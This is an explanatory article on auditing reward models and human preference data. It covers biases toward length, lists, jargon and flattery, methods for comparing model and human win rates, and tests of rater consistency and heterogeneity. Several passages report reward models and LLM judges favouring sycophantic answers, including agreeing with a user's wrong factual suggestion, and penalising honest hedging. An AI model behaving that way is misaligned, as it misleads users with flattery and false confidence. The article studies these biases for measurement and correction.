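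A reward model's preference for a feature should be compared with people's preference, not with 50%. The reward models picked the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, which is close to even, but people picked it only 20.9% of the time, a gap of about 27 points. The reward models picked the answer with lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, so that high rate doesn't show that they favor structure more than people do.

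Some studies use 50% as the benchmark. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took 200 answers for each of several formatting patterns, removed the pattern and asked various models to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo favored bold text in 89.5% of pairs and emojis in 86.75%. Both rates are far above 50%, but without human votes on the same pairs, we can't tell how much they exceed people's own preference for these features.

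People chose the more sycophantic answer in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models were close to that rate. The LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A team that replaces its raters with an LLM judge could therefore introduce a bias toward flattery that neither its raters nor its old reward model had.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices on these pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so on average people mildly avoided the features while the reward model favored them.

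These figures call for caution for three reasons. First, three of the authors judged vagueness themselves, and they had picked technical questions because they considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw there. An independent panel might be more forgiving. Second, the raters for the other four features were crowdworkers in the US and the UK who may not have labeled any of the Skywork data. The model excess is meant to compare a reward model with the people it learned from, so part of each gap could reflect differences between those people and the crowdworkers. Third, with 100 pairs, the gap for a single reward model has a margin of error of about 13 points. That is small enough to detect a gap of 27 points, but detecting one of 5 points would take more than 600 pairs.

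### A trap in counting wins

Suppose that for every pair in a test, any rater has a 62% chance of choosing the longer answer, and that a reward model has learned this perfectly. The model gives the longer answer a 62% chance of winning each pair, so it always scores the longer answer 0.49 higher.

Its skew is 100%, because skew counts only which score is higher. Its miscalibration is not zero either. With three raters per pair, the votes fall as follows:

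| Votes for the longer answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 24% |
| 2 of 3 | 44% |
| 1 of 3 | 27% |
| 0 of 3 | 5% |

The majority picks the shorter answer in 32% of pairs, and the reward model conflicts with the majority in all of them. No reward model could do better, because nothing in the answers predicts which pairs these will be. A model that chose the shorter answer at random in 32% of pairs would match the human majority's skew of 68%, but it would conflict with the majority in 44% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe an ideal model as one with zero miscalibration and a skew close to the human figure. In this example, zero miscalibration is impossible, and moving closer to the human skew increases miscalibration.

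Worse still, neither measure can distinguish this perfect reward model from a badly biased one:

| Chance the reward model gives the longer answer | Skew | Miscalibration | Model excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 32% | −11 points |
| 62% | 100% | 32% | 0 points |
| 95% | 100% | 32% | +33 points |

The remedy is to compare probabilities with win rates. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each difference in score into a predicted chance that the altered answer wins. The analyst averages these predictions over all pairs and subtracts the share of individual human votes that the altered answer received, counting a tie as half a vote:

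model excess = average of 1 / (1 + e^−Δs) − average human vote share

Taking the log-odds of both averages before subtracting gives the excess on the other scale.

Some reward models are overconfident in general, so their predictions on the controlled pairs will be too extreme regardless of the feature. To correct for this, an analyst can find the single multiplier for score differences that makes the predictions fit ordinary held-out pairs, and apply it before the test. If an LLM judge outputs only a winner, the analyst can run it several times on each pair, in both orders, and use the win rate as the probability.

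The way developers merge votes can also create an excess. If they kept only the majority of three votes, a 62% preference among raters became 68% in the training data. A reward model that learned the 68% accurately would show an excess of 6 points over individual votes. The merging causes this excess, so training on individual votes would remove it.

A reward model can match the human average while being wrong on each type of prompt, so analysts should break the results down by prompt type wherever there are enough pairs.

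An audit should therefore report the full distribution of votes as well as the majority. If three raters voted at random, they would be unanimous on 25% of pairs. In the data from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the unanimous share works out to 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. (They may have counted two matching votes and a tie as a split, which would explain a share below 25%.) When most majorities are 2 to 1, many of the reward model's conflicts with them are noise, so a miscalibration rate of 41% for sycophancy is weak evidence of a defect. A rate above 50% for vagueness is much stronger evidence, because raters were unanimous on more than half of those pairs.

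The gap for length remains despite this objection, though it may be smaller than it looks because majority voting exaggerates any preference. If all the pairs were alike, the longer answer would need about 39% of individual votes to win 33.7% of majorities. People still tended to prefer the shorter answers, while the reward models chose the longer ones more than half the time.

Split votes can come from raters with consistently different preferences or from raters who were guessing. Each crowdworker in this study judged at most three pairs per feature, too few to show whether any of them had a consistent preference.

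### Where the excess comes from

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the labels. In the Skywork training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time in the same data, but people chose them only 20.9% of the time on the controlled pairs. Technical vocabulary probably tends to appear in better-informed answers, so rewarding it works on ordinary pairs but fails on pairs where the answer with more jargon shows no more expertise.

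Other differences could contribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable, so people may react more strongly to jargon in a controlled pair than they would in ordinary use. The two groups of raters were also different.

A reward model can pick up a lean from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with at most 71,600 pairs and removed every example that contained a list. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one:

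| Added pairs, relative to the original data | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was about 100 pairs. The effect was stronger than it would usually be, because the added pairs were the only evidence about lists and lists won in all of them. In ordinary data lists sometimes lose, which limits what the reward model can learn from a hundred pairs. Still, a developer who checks only the overall quality of a dataset could easily miss a preference for lists that comes from 0.14% of it.

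The labels may also come from a language model. Zhang and colleagues compared about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena with GPT-4's judgments in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the answers that people preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected, compared with 42.8% and 16.8% for GPT-4. People and GPT-4 judged different answers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences for formatting are typically stronger than people's. A reward model that copies GPT-4 perfectly would favor formatting more than people do, but no more than its own training labels do.

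Disagreement among raters may itself bias a reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. The researchers helped prevent this by writing out in advance what each pair was supposed to reward and using those descriptions to avoid conflicts.

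One possible explanation is that opposite preferences cancel out. Suppose half the raters want detail and half want brevity. Across all the labels, detail then doesn't predict which answer will win. If lists win 54% of the time with both groups, formatting is the best predictor left, and the reward model has little else to learn from. Lists may win even if neither group cares about them, because the models that write the clearest answers also use more lists.

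If this is right, disagreement among raters may be part of the reason a reward model favors a feature more than people do. But the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues give no figures, and they left the finding out of the main part of their paper because they consider it under-studied. To test it directly, researchers could train one reward model on pairs where the raters agreed and another on an equal number where they split, with similar prompts in both sets. They could then compare how far each model's preference for the feature exceeds people's on the same controlled pairs.

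### Newer reward models

Reward models have changed since those experiments, not always as expected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led a major leaderboard at the time. They judged the models by accuracy and didn't collect human votes, so their results show errors but not how much of each error raters share.

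Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school math problems. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a short and a long version of the correct answer, which averaged 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but picked it much more often when it was long. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Teams that test only for a preference for long answers would miss this overcorrection.

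Ordinary correlations can also hide overcorrection. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that overcorrected, still had a correlation of 0.27 between length and score on a broad set of existing answers, perhaps because the longer answers in that set were better.

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short factual answers. All five reward models preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, although the hedge better reflects the answer's reliability. Hedging the correct answer reduced the rate at which the models chose it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. This bias against hedging contrasts with the bias toward vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. An answer can have either trait without the other, so an audit should test hedging and vagueness separately.

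Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy using only questions on which the reward model had already ranked the correct answer highest. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The lowest rate was for a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, and the highest was for the oldest of the five models. The second highest, 58%, was for a recent model from the research institute Ai2. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models favored agreement about as much as people did. Both results can be true, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions about opinions, where agreeing is often harmless, while Fein and colleagues asked about facts.

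Fein and colleagues also found that reward model scores rose or fell slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. Controlled pairs from a single rewriter can't detect this effect, because both answers are in the same style. Repeating part of the test with a second rewriter would show whether the results depend on the choice of rewriter.

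### Length or content?

Length is the hardest of these features to isolate. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. But on the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected the longer version. This is probably because longer answers in ordinary data tend to contain more of what people want, whereas an instruction to lengthen an answer and change nothing else mostly produces padding.

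Teams without controlled pairs often turn to length-controlled regression. In its simplest form, it predicts the choice from the difference in length and whatever other differences the analyst has measured:

log-odds that A wins = b × (length of A − length of B) + other measured differences

The analyst estimates *b*, then sets the length term to zero to predict how people would have chosen between answers of equal length. This works only if the regression includes everything that both affects the choice and varies with length. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.1 to the log-odds by themselves, and typically bring one more relevant point, which adds 0.3. A regression without a count of relevant points will estimate *b* as 0.4 per 100 words. Setting the length term to zero would then also remove the credit that raters gave for content, so three quarters of the correction would be a mistake.

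The regression also needs enough pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one, and it has to assume a shape for the effect, such as an equal gain for every extra word. Both requirements cause problems with the data in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work on 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate, and asked practicing lawyers to choose between them. The lawyers chose the higher level 66.9% of the time, but the higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a regression on these data has almost no way to separate quality from length.

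Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the target for the new version would be 2,600. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on pairs they had seen before in the original form. The excellent output had won 70.3% of these comparisons with the original lengths, and it won 43.7% with the lengths reversed.

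To divide the original advantage, they assume that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that reversing the lengths changes nothing else. Let L be the part that goes with length and Q the rest:

- before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
- after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. With only 12 participants, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

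Yang and colleagues decline to call this a length bias. In legal work, a longer memo may cover more exceptions and counterarguments, which lawyers have good reason to value. The extra words in the new versions of the weaker outputs may also have added useful analysis. If so, Q changed between the two rounds, and the equations attribute an improvement in content to length.

Their data also give reason to doubt that every extra word counts equally. The higher-level output won 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest differences in length (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of those with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). A regression on the size of the difference would show little effect, yet the win rate changed by 27 points depending on which answer was longer. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer while paying little attention to how much longer it was.

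This problem affects the model excess less than it affects a lean measured on its own, because people and the reward model judge the same pairs and so both see any extra content. An excess of 15 points is therefore real whatever the longer answers contain, but it remains uncertain whether the reward model overvalues the length itself or the extra content.

A third version of each answer can settle whether the reward model overvalues length or additional content. Besides the short necklace answer and its padded version, a researcher would write one that is as long as the padded version but adds useful advice. Comparing the short and padded answers measures the response to length, and comparing the two long answers measures the response to content at a fixed length. If the reward model responds more strongly than people do only in the first comparison, it overvalues length. If it matches people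 there but responds more strongly in the second, it overvalues additional content, and a length penalty would target the wrong feature.

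## Testing whether raters give the same answer twice

When three people judge a controlled pair, their votes often split. Before treating a split as a difference in taste, an analyst needs to know whether each person would vote the same way again. Two raters who pick at random disagree on about half of all pairs, and a separate reward model for each would be fitted to noise.

### Four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to test whether a label reflects a preference:

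| Check | What the rater judges | What failing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same item later | The same pair in another session | The rater has no preference |
| Reworded item | The same content in different words | The wording shaped the preference |
| Swapped order | The same two answers in the opposite order | The rater is using a shortcut, such as picking the first answer |
| Related items | Different pairs that bear on the same value or feature | The rater has no general position, or an unsettled one |

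For the first three checks, a rater's score is the share of items on which the two choices match. Someone who tosses a coin scores 50%, and someone who picks the longer answer with a 70% chance each time scores 58%. A score a little above 50% therefore doesn't show a settled preference.

The plain repeat should come first because it gives the baseline for the others. If raters change 30% of their choices when they see the same pair again and 35% when they see a reworded version, the rewording accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats.

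### Answers without a settled preference

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from Converse's 1964 study of political opinions. Later survey research found that answers shift considerably when people can say "I don't know".

A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues take the term from a 1995 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate them on a numerical scale. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, even though the two rates mean the same thing.

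A constructed preference carries some information because it shows which considerations can sway the rater, while a non-attitude carries none. Both can produce the same erratic answers, so Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by the content being rated. They assume nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, whereas a reply to a political question gives people several reasonable things to weigh.

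### Two datasets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in PRISM, where participants scored answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. They called a pair of very similar items inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points, and 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

Many of these pairs are not true repeats, because the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, even though the prompts nearly always matched exactly. Someone who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a poor answer to the same question is not being inconsistent. The problem is probably worse in a robustness check on a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, which found 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM displayed up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in all. Most of the wider pool may therefore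 be different answers to the same prompt.

Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
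| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected only repeats that differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether a stable preference was plausible. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This is weak support for the categories, because generic content was one of the signs they used to identify non-attitudes.

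It is also unclear how many of the 44 cases involve a change over time. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM displayed two answers from the same model together, and the two could come out identical. Some of the prompts, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Some raters may therefore have given different scores to two copies of an answer on the same screen, perhaps because they thought they had to pick a winner. (The three "Hello" scores must come from at least two turns, since later turns had only two answers each.)

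The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They rated only users' requests, not AI answers. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. The ratings within a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

This figure overstates the inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. In 106 of the 240 cases (44%), a rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers count as consistent in a later analysis.

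The remaining three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair asked for the same thing. Ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

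Without identical prompts shown twice, we can't be sure how much of this comes from the wording, but the averages help. Ratings averaged 79.6 for one reactor prompt and 64.7 for the other. Random changes of mind would mostly cancel out across 91 raters, so the wording probably mattered, or the two requests were less alike than the researchers thought. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters also gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The wording had no shared effect there, and the differences look more like individual raters being inconsistent.

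### How often do people repeat a choice?

A rater's scores can change even when their preferences don't. They might give two answers 80 and 60 one day and 65 and 45 the next, while preferring the same answer both times. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts who compared items for aesthetic quality agreed more with one another than experts who scored each item separately. That result concerns agreement between people, but it's another reason not to apply the PRISM figures directly to pairwise labels.

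*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small, direct test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked, only one of which used personal information about them. When they repeated the comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 (68%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". Strong preferences were expected to be more stable, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. The researchers still decided to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

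If raters had an 80% chance of picking their usual favorite each time, their repeat rate would be 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In that case, even a perfect reward model could predict only 80% of individual labels. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because raters could also choose "about the same", and some mismatches may be ties instead of reversals.

People are inconsistent in other settings too. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that 200 people, asked the same questions two weeks apart, repeated 80% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, but only 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire. Their overall scores on each personality trait were still stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two sessions, because changes on individual questions largely averaged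 out. Similarly, a rater could waver on single pairs but still show a preference for short answers across a hundred pairs.

A choice can also be unstable because both answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three answers to a prompt instead of choosing a winner. They accepted 65% of the answers. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three people who judged them. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a consensus that picking a single winner would hide, with different answers valid from different cultural points of view. However, if people had accepted 65% of answers at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The high acceptance rate is enough to explain why even a careful rater's forced choice might change from one day to the next.

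### The danger in removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that dropping raters who give unstable labels can change the results, because those raters' judgments differ systematically from the others'. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The researchers also simulated majority votes among five raters and report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

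The headline figure of about 18.6% appears to combine two results. Of the 150 prompts, 17 (11.3%) got a different verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 (7.3%) did when only the less consistent ones voted. Removing the less consistent raters therefore seems to flip 11.3% of verdicts. Some would flip anyway, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, on which a panel of five can easily go either way. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the raters votes.

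A more serious problem is that their measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. It takes a rater's scores for all prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divides their variance by the variance expected for random groups of prompts that the same person rated:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of random groups

Suppose two people rate five privacy prompts that range from mild to severe. One gives 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random groups of either person's scores have a variance of 1,000, dividing each person's variance on the privacy prompts by that figure gives ratios of 0.006 and 0.8. The second rater looks far less consistent by this measure, but ranked the prompts by severity and might give the same scores next week. The first rater is also harsher, condemning every prompt in the theme.

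This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm ratings. If so, filtering by this measure would remove a point of view, because it would drop people who judge case by case and keep those who object to entire subjects. Li and colleagues found that some differences in harm ratings are systematic. For instance, raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated raters gave lower ones. Safety models also predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted the models to individual raters.

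Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency, so checking the demographics of the raters who remain after filtering won't reveal a lost viewpoint. In their model, the theme accounts for about half the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and stable differences between raters account for only 11%. Fixing the prompts or instructions for the worst themes may therefore help more than dismissing raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

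Even with true repeats, it's hard to judge how consistent an individual rater is. If a project tests raters on 20 repeats and drops everyone who scores below 60%, a rater who repeats 70% of choices on average has an 11% chance of being dropped. It's safer to give unstable labels less weight than to exclude people, and to check first whether the raters who would lose influence have different preferences from the rest.

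Some researchers would skip the categories and use a better noise model. A Bradley-Terry model can include a separate noise level for each rater and extra terms for difficult items, so it can estimate which labels are reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models but reply that the categories need different treatment: a project should discard non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix the task when it causes artifacts, and keep genuine preferences. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that skew toward lenient harm ratings.

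The point about direction is weaker, because a model with a term for each rater's strictness can handle a consistent lean toward leniency. The point about treatment is stronger. A noise model can estimate that a label is unreliable, but a developer can't tell from that estimate whether to rewrite the instructions or add a tie option. Both approaches also need raters to judge some items more than once, because a model can't otherwise reliably separate a noisy rater from one with unusual tastes.

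### Stress and fatigue

A rater's judgment may also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for this that focuses mainly on sustained stress and distress rather than ordinary tiredness. Its hypothesis is that raters under strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and are slow to suggest solutions. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself, or from content moderation they also do for the same contractor.

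More labels would not remove such an effect. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the win rate of comforting answers by 15 points, the overall win rate of those answers rises by 3 points no matter how large the dataset is. Repeats might not reveal the effect either, because a rater who is under the same strain in both sessions will make the same choice twice and pass the check.

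The audit checks whether a rater's labels drift within a work session or over weeks or months. After accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions, it compares any drift with signs of strain, such as the share of sensitive prompts the rater has seen recently. If preferences stay stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis that strain changes them loses support.

Nobody has yet reported running this audit on real preference data. The main prediction is that raters come to prefer comforting answers more as they are exposed to more distressing content, and testing it requires records that AI companies and their contractors keep private. The paper describes a planned pilot study on three publicly available versions of the language model Tulu 3, which would test whether its measures of emotional style work on model outputs. The pilot would not show whether raters' stress caused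 any of that style.

A project with timestamps and rater codes can run a simpler test for fatigue. It can show the pairs in random order, so that late pairs are no harder on average than early ones, and compare how often each rater prefers the longer response in the first and last half hour of a session. If that preference grows, tired raters may be using length as a shortcut.

### Consistent raters who read the question differently

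None of the four checks can detect raters who each read "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. Test designers have a method for a similar problem, differential item functioning, in which people from two groups answer a question differently even though they are equal in whatever the test measures. For example, a math question about cricket scores may be harder for students who don't know the game than for equally able students who do.

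To apply this to preference data, an analyst first checks that two groups of raters behave alike on ordinary pairs, then looks for a type of pair on which they differ. Suppose both groups choose the more accurate answer 75% of the time, but on pairs with one sympathetic and one informative reply, one group picks the sympathetic reply 70% of the time and the other 35%. In log-odds, those rates are 0.85 and −0.62. Overall strictness or carelessness can't explain the gap of 1.47.

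Rasch models are a common tool for this kind of analysis. They split a rating into separate contributions from the thing rated, the question and the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to a set of social media comments that people had rated on ten questions about hate speech. The model gives the log-odds that a rater chooses one response, such as "strongly agree", over the one just below it:

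log-odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how difficult the question is to endorse, α is the rater's severity and τ is the threshold for that response. A rater with high severity needs more evidence before calling something hateful. The researchers then subtract another term, β, which lets a rater's severity depend on the group that a comment targets. If β is zero for every group, the rater is equally severe for all of them.

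Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models as raters, placing them on a scale calibrated with human ratings. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had a β significantly different from zero. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity would predict, and they were generally less likely to do so for comments about gay people. An average severity score would have hidden this pattern. Sachdeva and Boudol also found that high agreement can hide a question that works badly. The models agreed well on whether comments called for violence, but the thresholds for the possible responses were out of order.

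The study demonstrates the method but doesn't show how human raters interpret "helpful". In a preference project, types of answer, such as sympathetic or informative, would replace the target groups, and β would measure how a group of raters responds to each type. Giving each rater their own β leads to the random slopes that analysts use to measure stable differences between people.

We can't tell from a nonzero β why two groups differ. They may understand the instruction differently, or they may want different things from a chatbot. To help separate these explanations, a project can randomly assign half of each group to answer "Which reply is more helpful?" and the other half to answer "Which reply would you rather receive?" If the groups differ on the first question but agree on the second, the word "helpful" is the likely cause, and the project should rewrite its instructions. If they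 differ just as much on both, they probably have different preferences.

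## Measuring stable differences between raters

Raters who make the same choices when asked again but disagree with one another probably want different things. To find out what, an analyst can read the pairs they disagree on and look for a cause, or measure how strongly each rater responds to a feature across many pairs. Reading the pairs gives only guesses about individual raters, but it suggests which features are worth measuring.

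### Why votes split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements between raters in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref. The researchers selected the pairs on which raters chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference, which were 39% of all pairs. HelpSteer2's raters had scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one. By the same rule, they selected 24% of pairs. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

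The researchers drew up ten causes from 100 of the selected pairs in each dataset, and a pair could have several:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, or how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how expert a reader to assume | 10% | 10% |
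| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so many splits had more than one cause. To see whether different readers would name the same causes, three of the authors coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.) The samples are also small, so the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of at least 10 points.

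Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and that treating them as noise is a mistake. The coding is not enough to show this. A reader who sees a split vote between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer will name verbosity as the cause, whether the raters have lasting tastes or would vote differently the next day. The coding also covers only pairs that split. If 40% of the pairs on which raters agreed also paired a long answer with a short one, differences in verbosity would be no more common where raters split than where they agreed.

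MultiPref's 39% doesn't prove lasting differences between raters either. Suppose all raters have the same taste and each picks the favorite in a pair 88% of the time. Four raters would then agree unanimously on 60% of pairs (0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴) and split on 40%. This calculation leaves out ties and slight preferences, but it shows that ordinary inconsistency could produce a similar rate.

Raters' own explanations help a little. Wang and colleagues searched the written reasons in HelpSteer3 for words such as "concise", "longer" and "detailed", and found at least one in 31.2% of them. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 46.5%, but its reasons were more than twice as long. Words about correctness were more common in both datasets. A mention of length doesn't show that the rater prefers longer or shorter answers, because "detailed" may be praise for the content. HelpSteer3 raters also had instructions to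 slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they considered tied, so some may have mentioned brevity only because they were following the guidelines.

A remark is better evidence about a person if it predicts their later choices on other prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this with the comments that PRISM participants wrote after each conversation. Their search found requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, and it missed most indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The relative importance people gave to general qualities such as creativity did not predict the weight they gave to length, so a project studying length preferences should ask raters about length specifically.

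### Giving each rater a slope

A regression can measure the trait itself. For a rater *i* who chooses between answers A and B:

log-odds that *i* picks A = a + bᵢ × (feature in A − feature in B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

If the feature is a bulleted list, the first difference is 1 when only A has a list, −1 when only B has one, and 0 otherwise. The slope bᵢ is the rater's own lean toward lists, in log-odds. The constant *a* accounts for any habit of picking the first answer, and the last term controls for length.

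Estimating everyone's slope separately would give unreliable results for raters with few labels. A random-slope model instead treats the slopes as draws from one population:

bᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The mean, μ, is the lean of a typical rater, so it measures the shared preference. The spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the slopes and measures rater heterogeneity. Each can be large or small whatever the other is:

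| Mean μ | Spread τ | How often the middle two-thirds of raters pick the list | Raters who lean against lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | None |
| 0 | 0.8 | 31% to 69% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% to 77% | 31% |

An analyst who pooled all the labels would find that lists win about 60% of the time in the first population and 59% in the third. The analyst would need the rater codes to see that nearly a third of the people in the third population would rather have no list.

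The choice of controls affects the estimated spread between raters as well as the mean. If answers with lists are usually longer and the regression has a single length coefficient *c* for all raters, differences in how much raters like length will look like differences in how much they like lists. Giving each rater their own slope for length solves this but requires more labels.

Slopes also depend on how attentive raters are, not only on their tastes. If an attentive rater picks the list 80% of the time, the slope is 1.39. A second rater with the same taste who guesses on half the pairs will pick it 65% of the time, for a slope of 0.62. The model will count this gap as heterogeneity, even though only their attention differs. But guessing can only pull a slope toward zero, not change its sign, so slopes on opposite sides of zero are much better evidence of different tastes than slopes that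 differ only in size.

Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, draw the same distinction in psychology, calling differences in the size of an effect quantitative and differences in its direction qualitative. For example, most people throw a ball farther with the right hand than with the left, but the effect is reversed for the roughly 9% who are left-handed, so the difference is qualitative. A single reward model can serve raters fairly well if they differ only quantitatively, since they would all choose the same winner when judging on one feature alone, but not if they want opposite things.

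### Why some raters only look unusual

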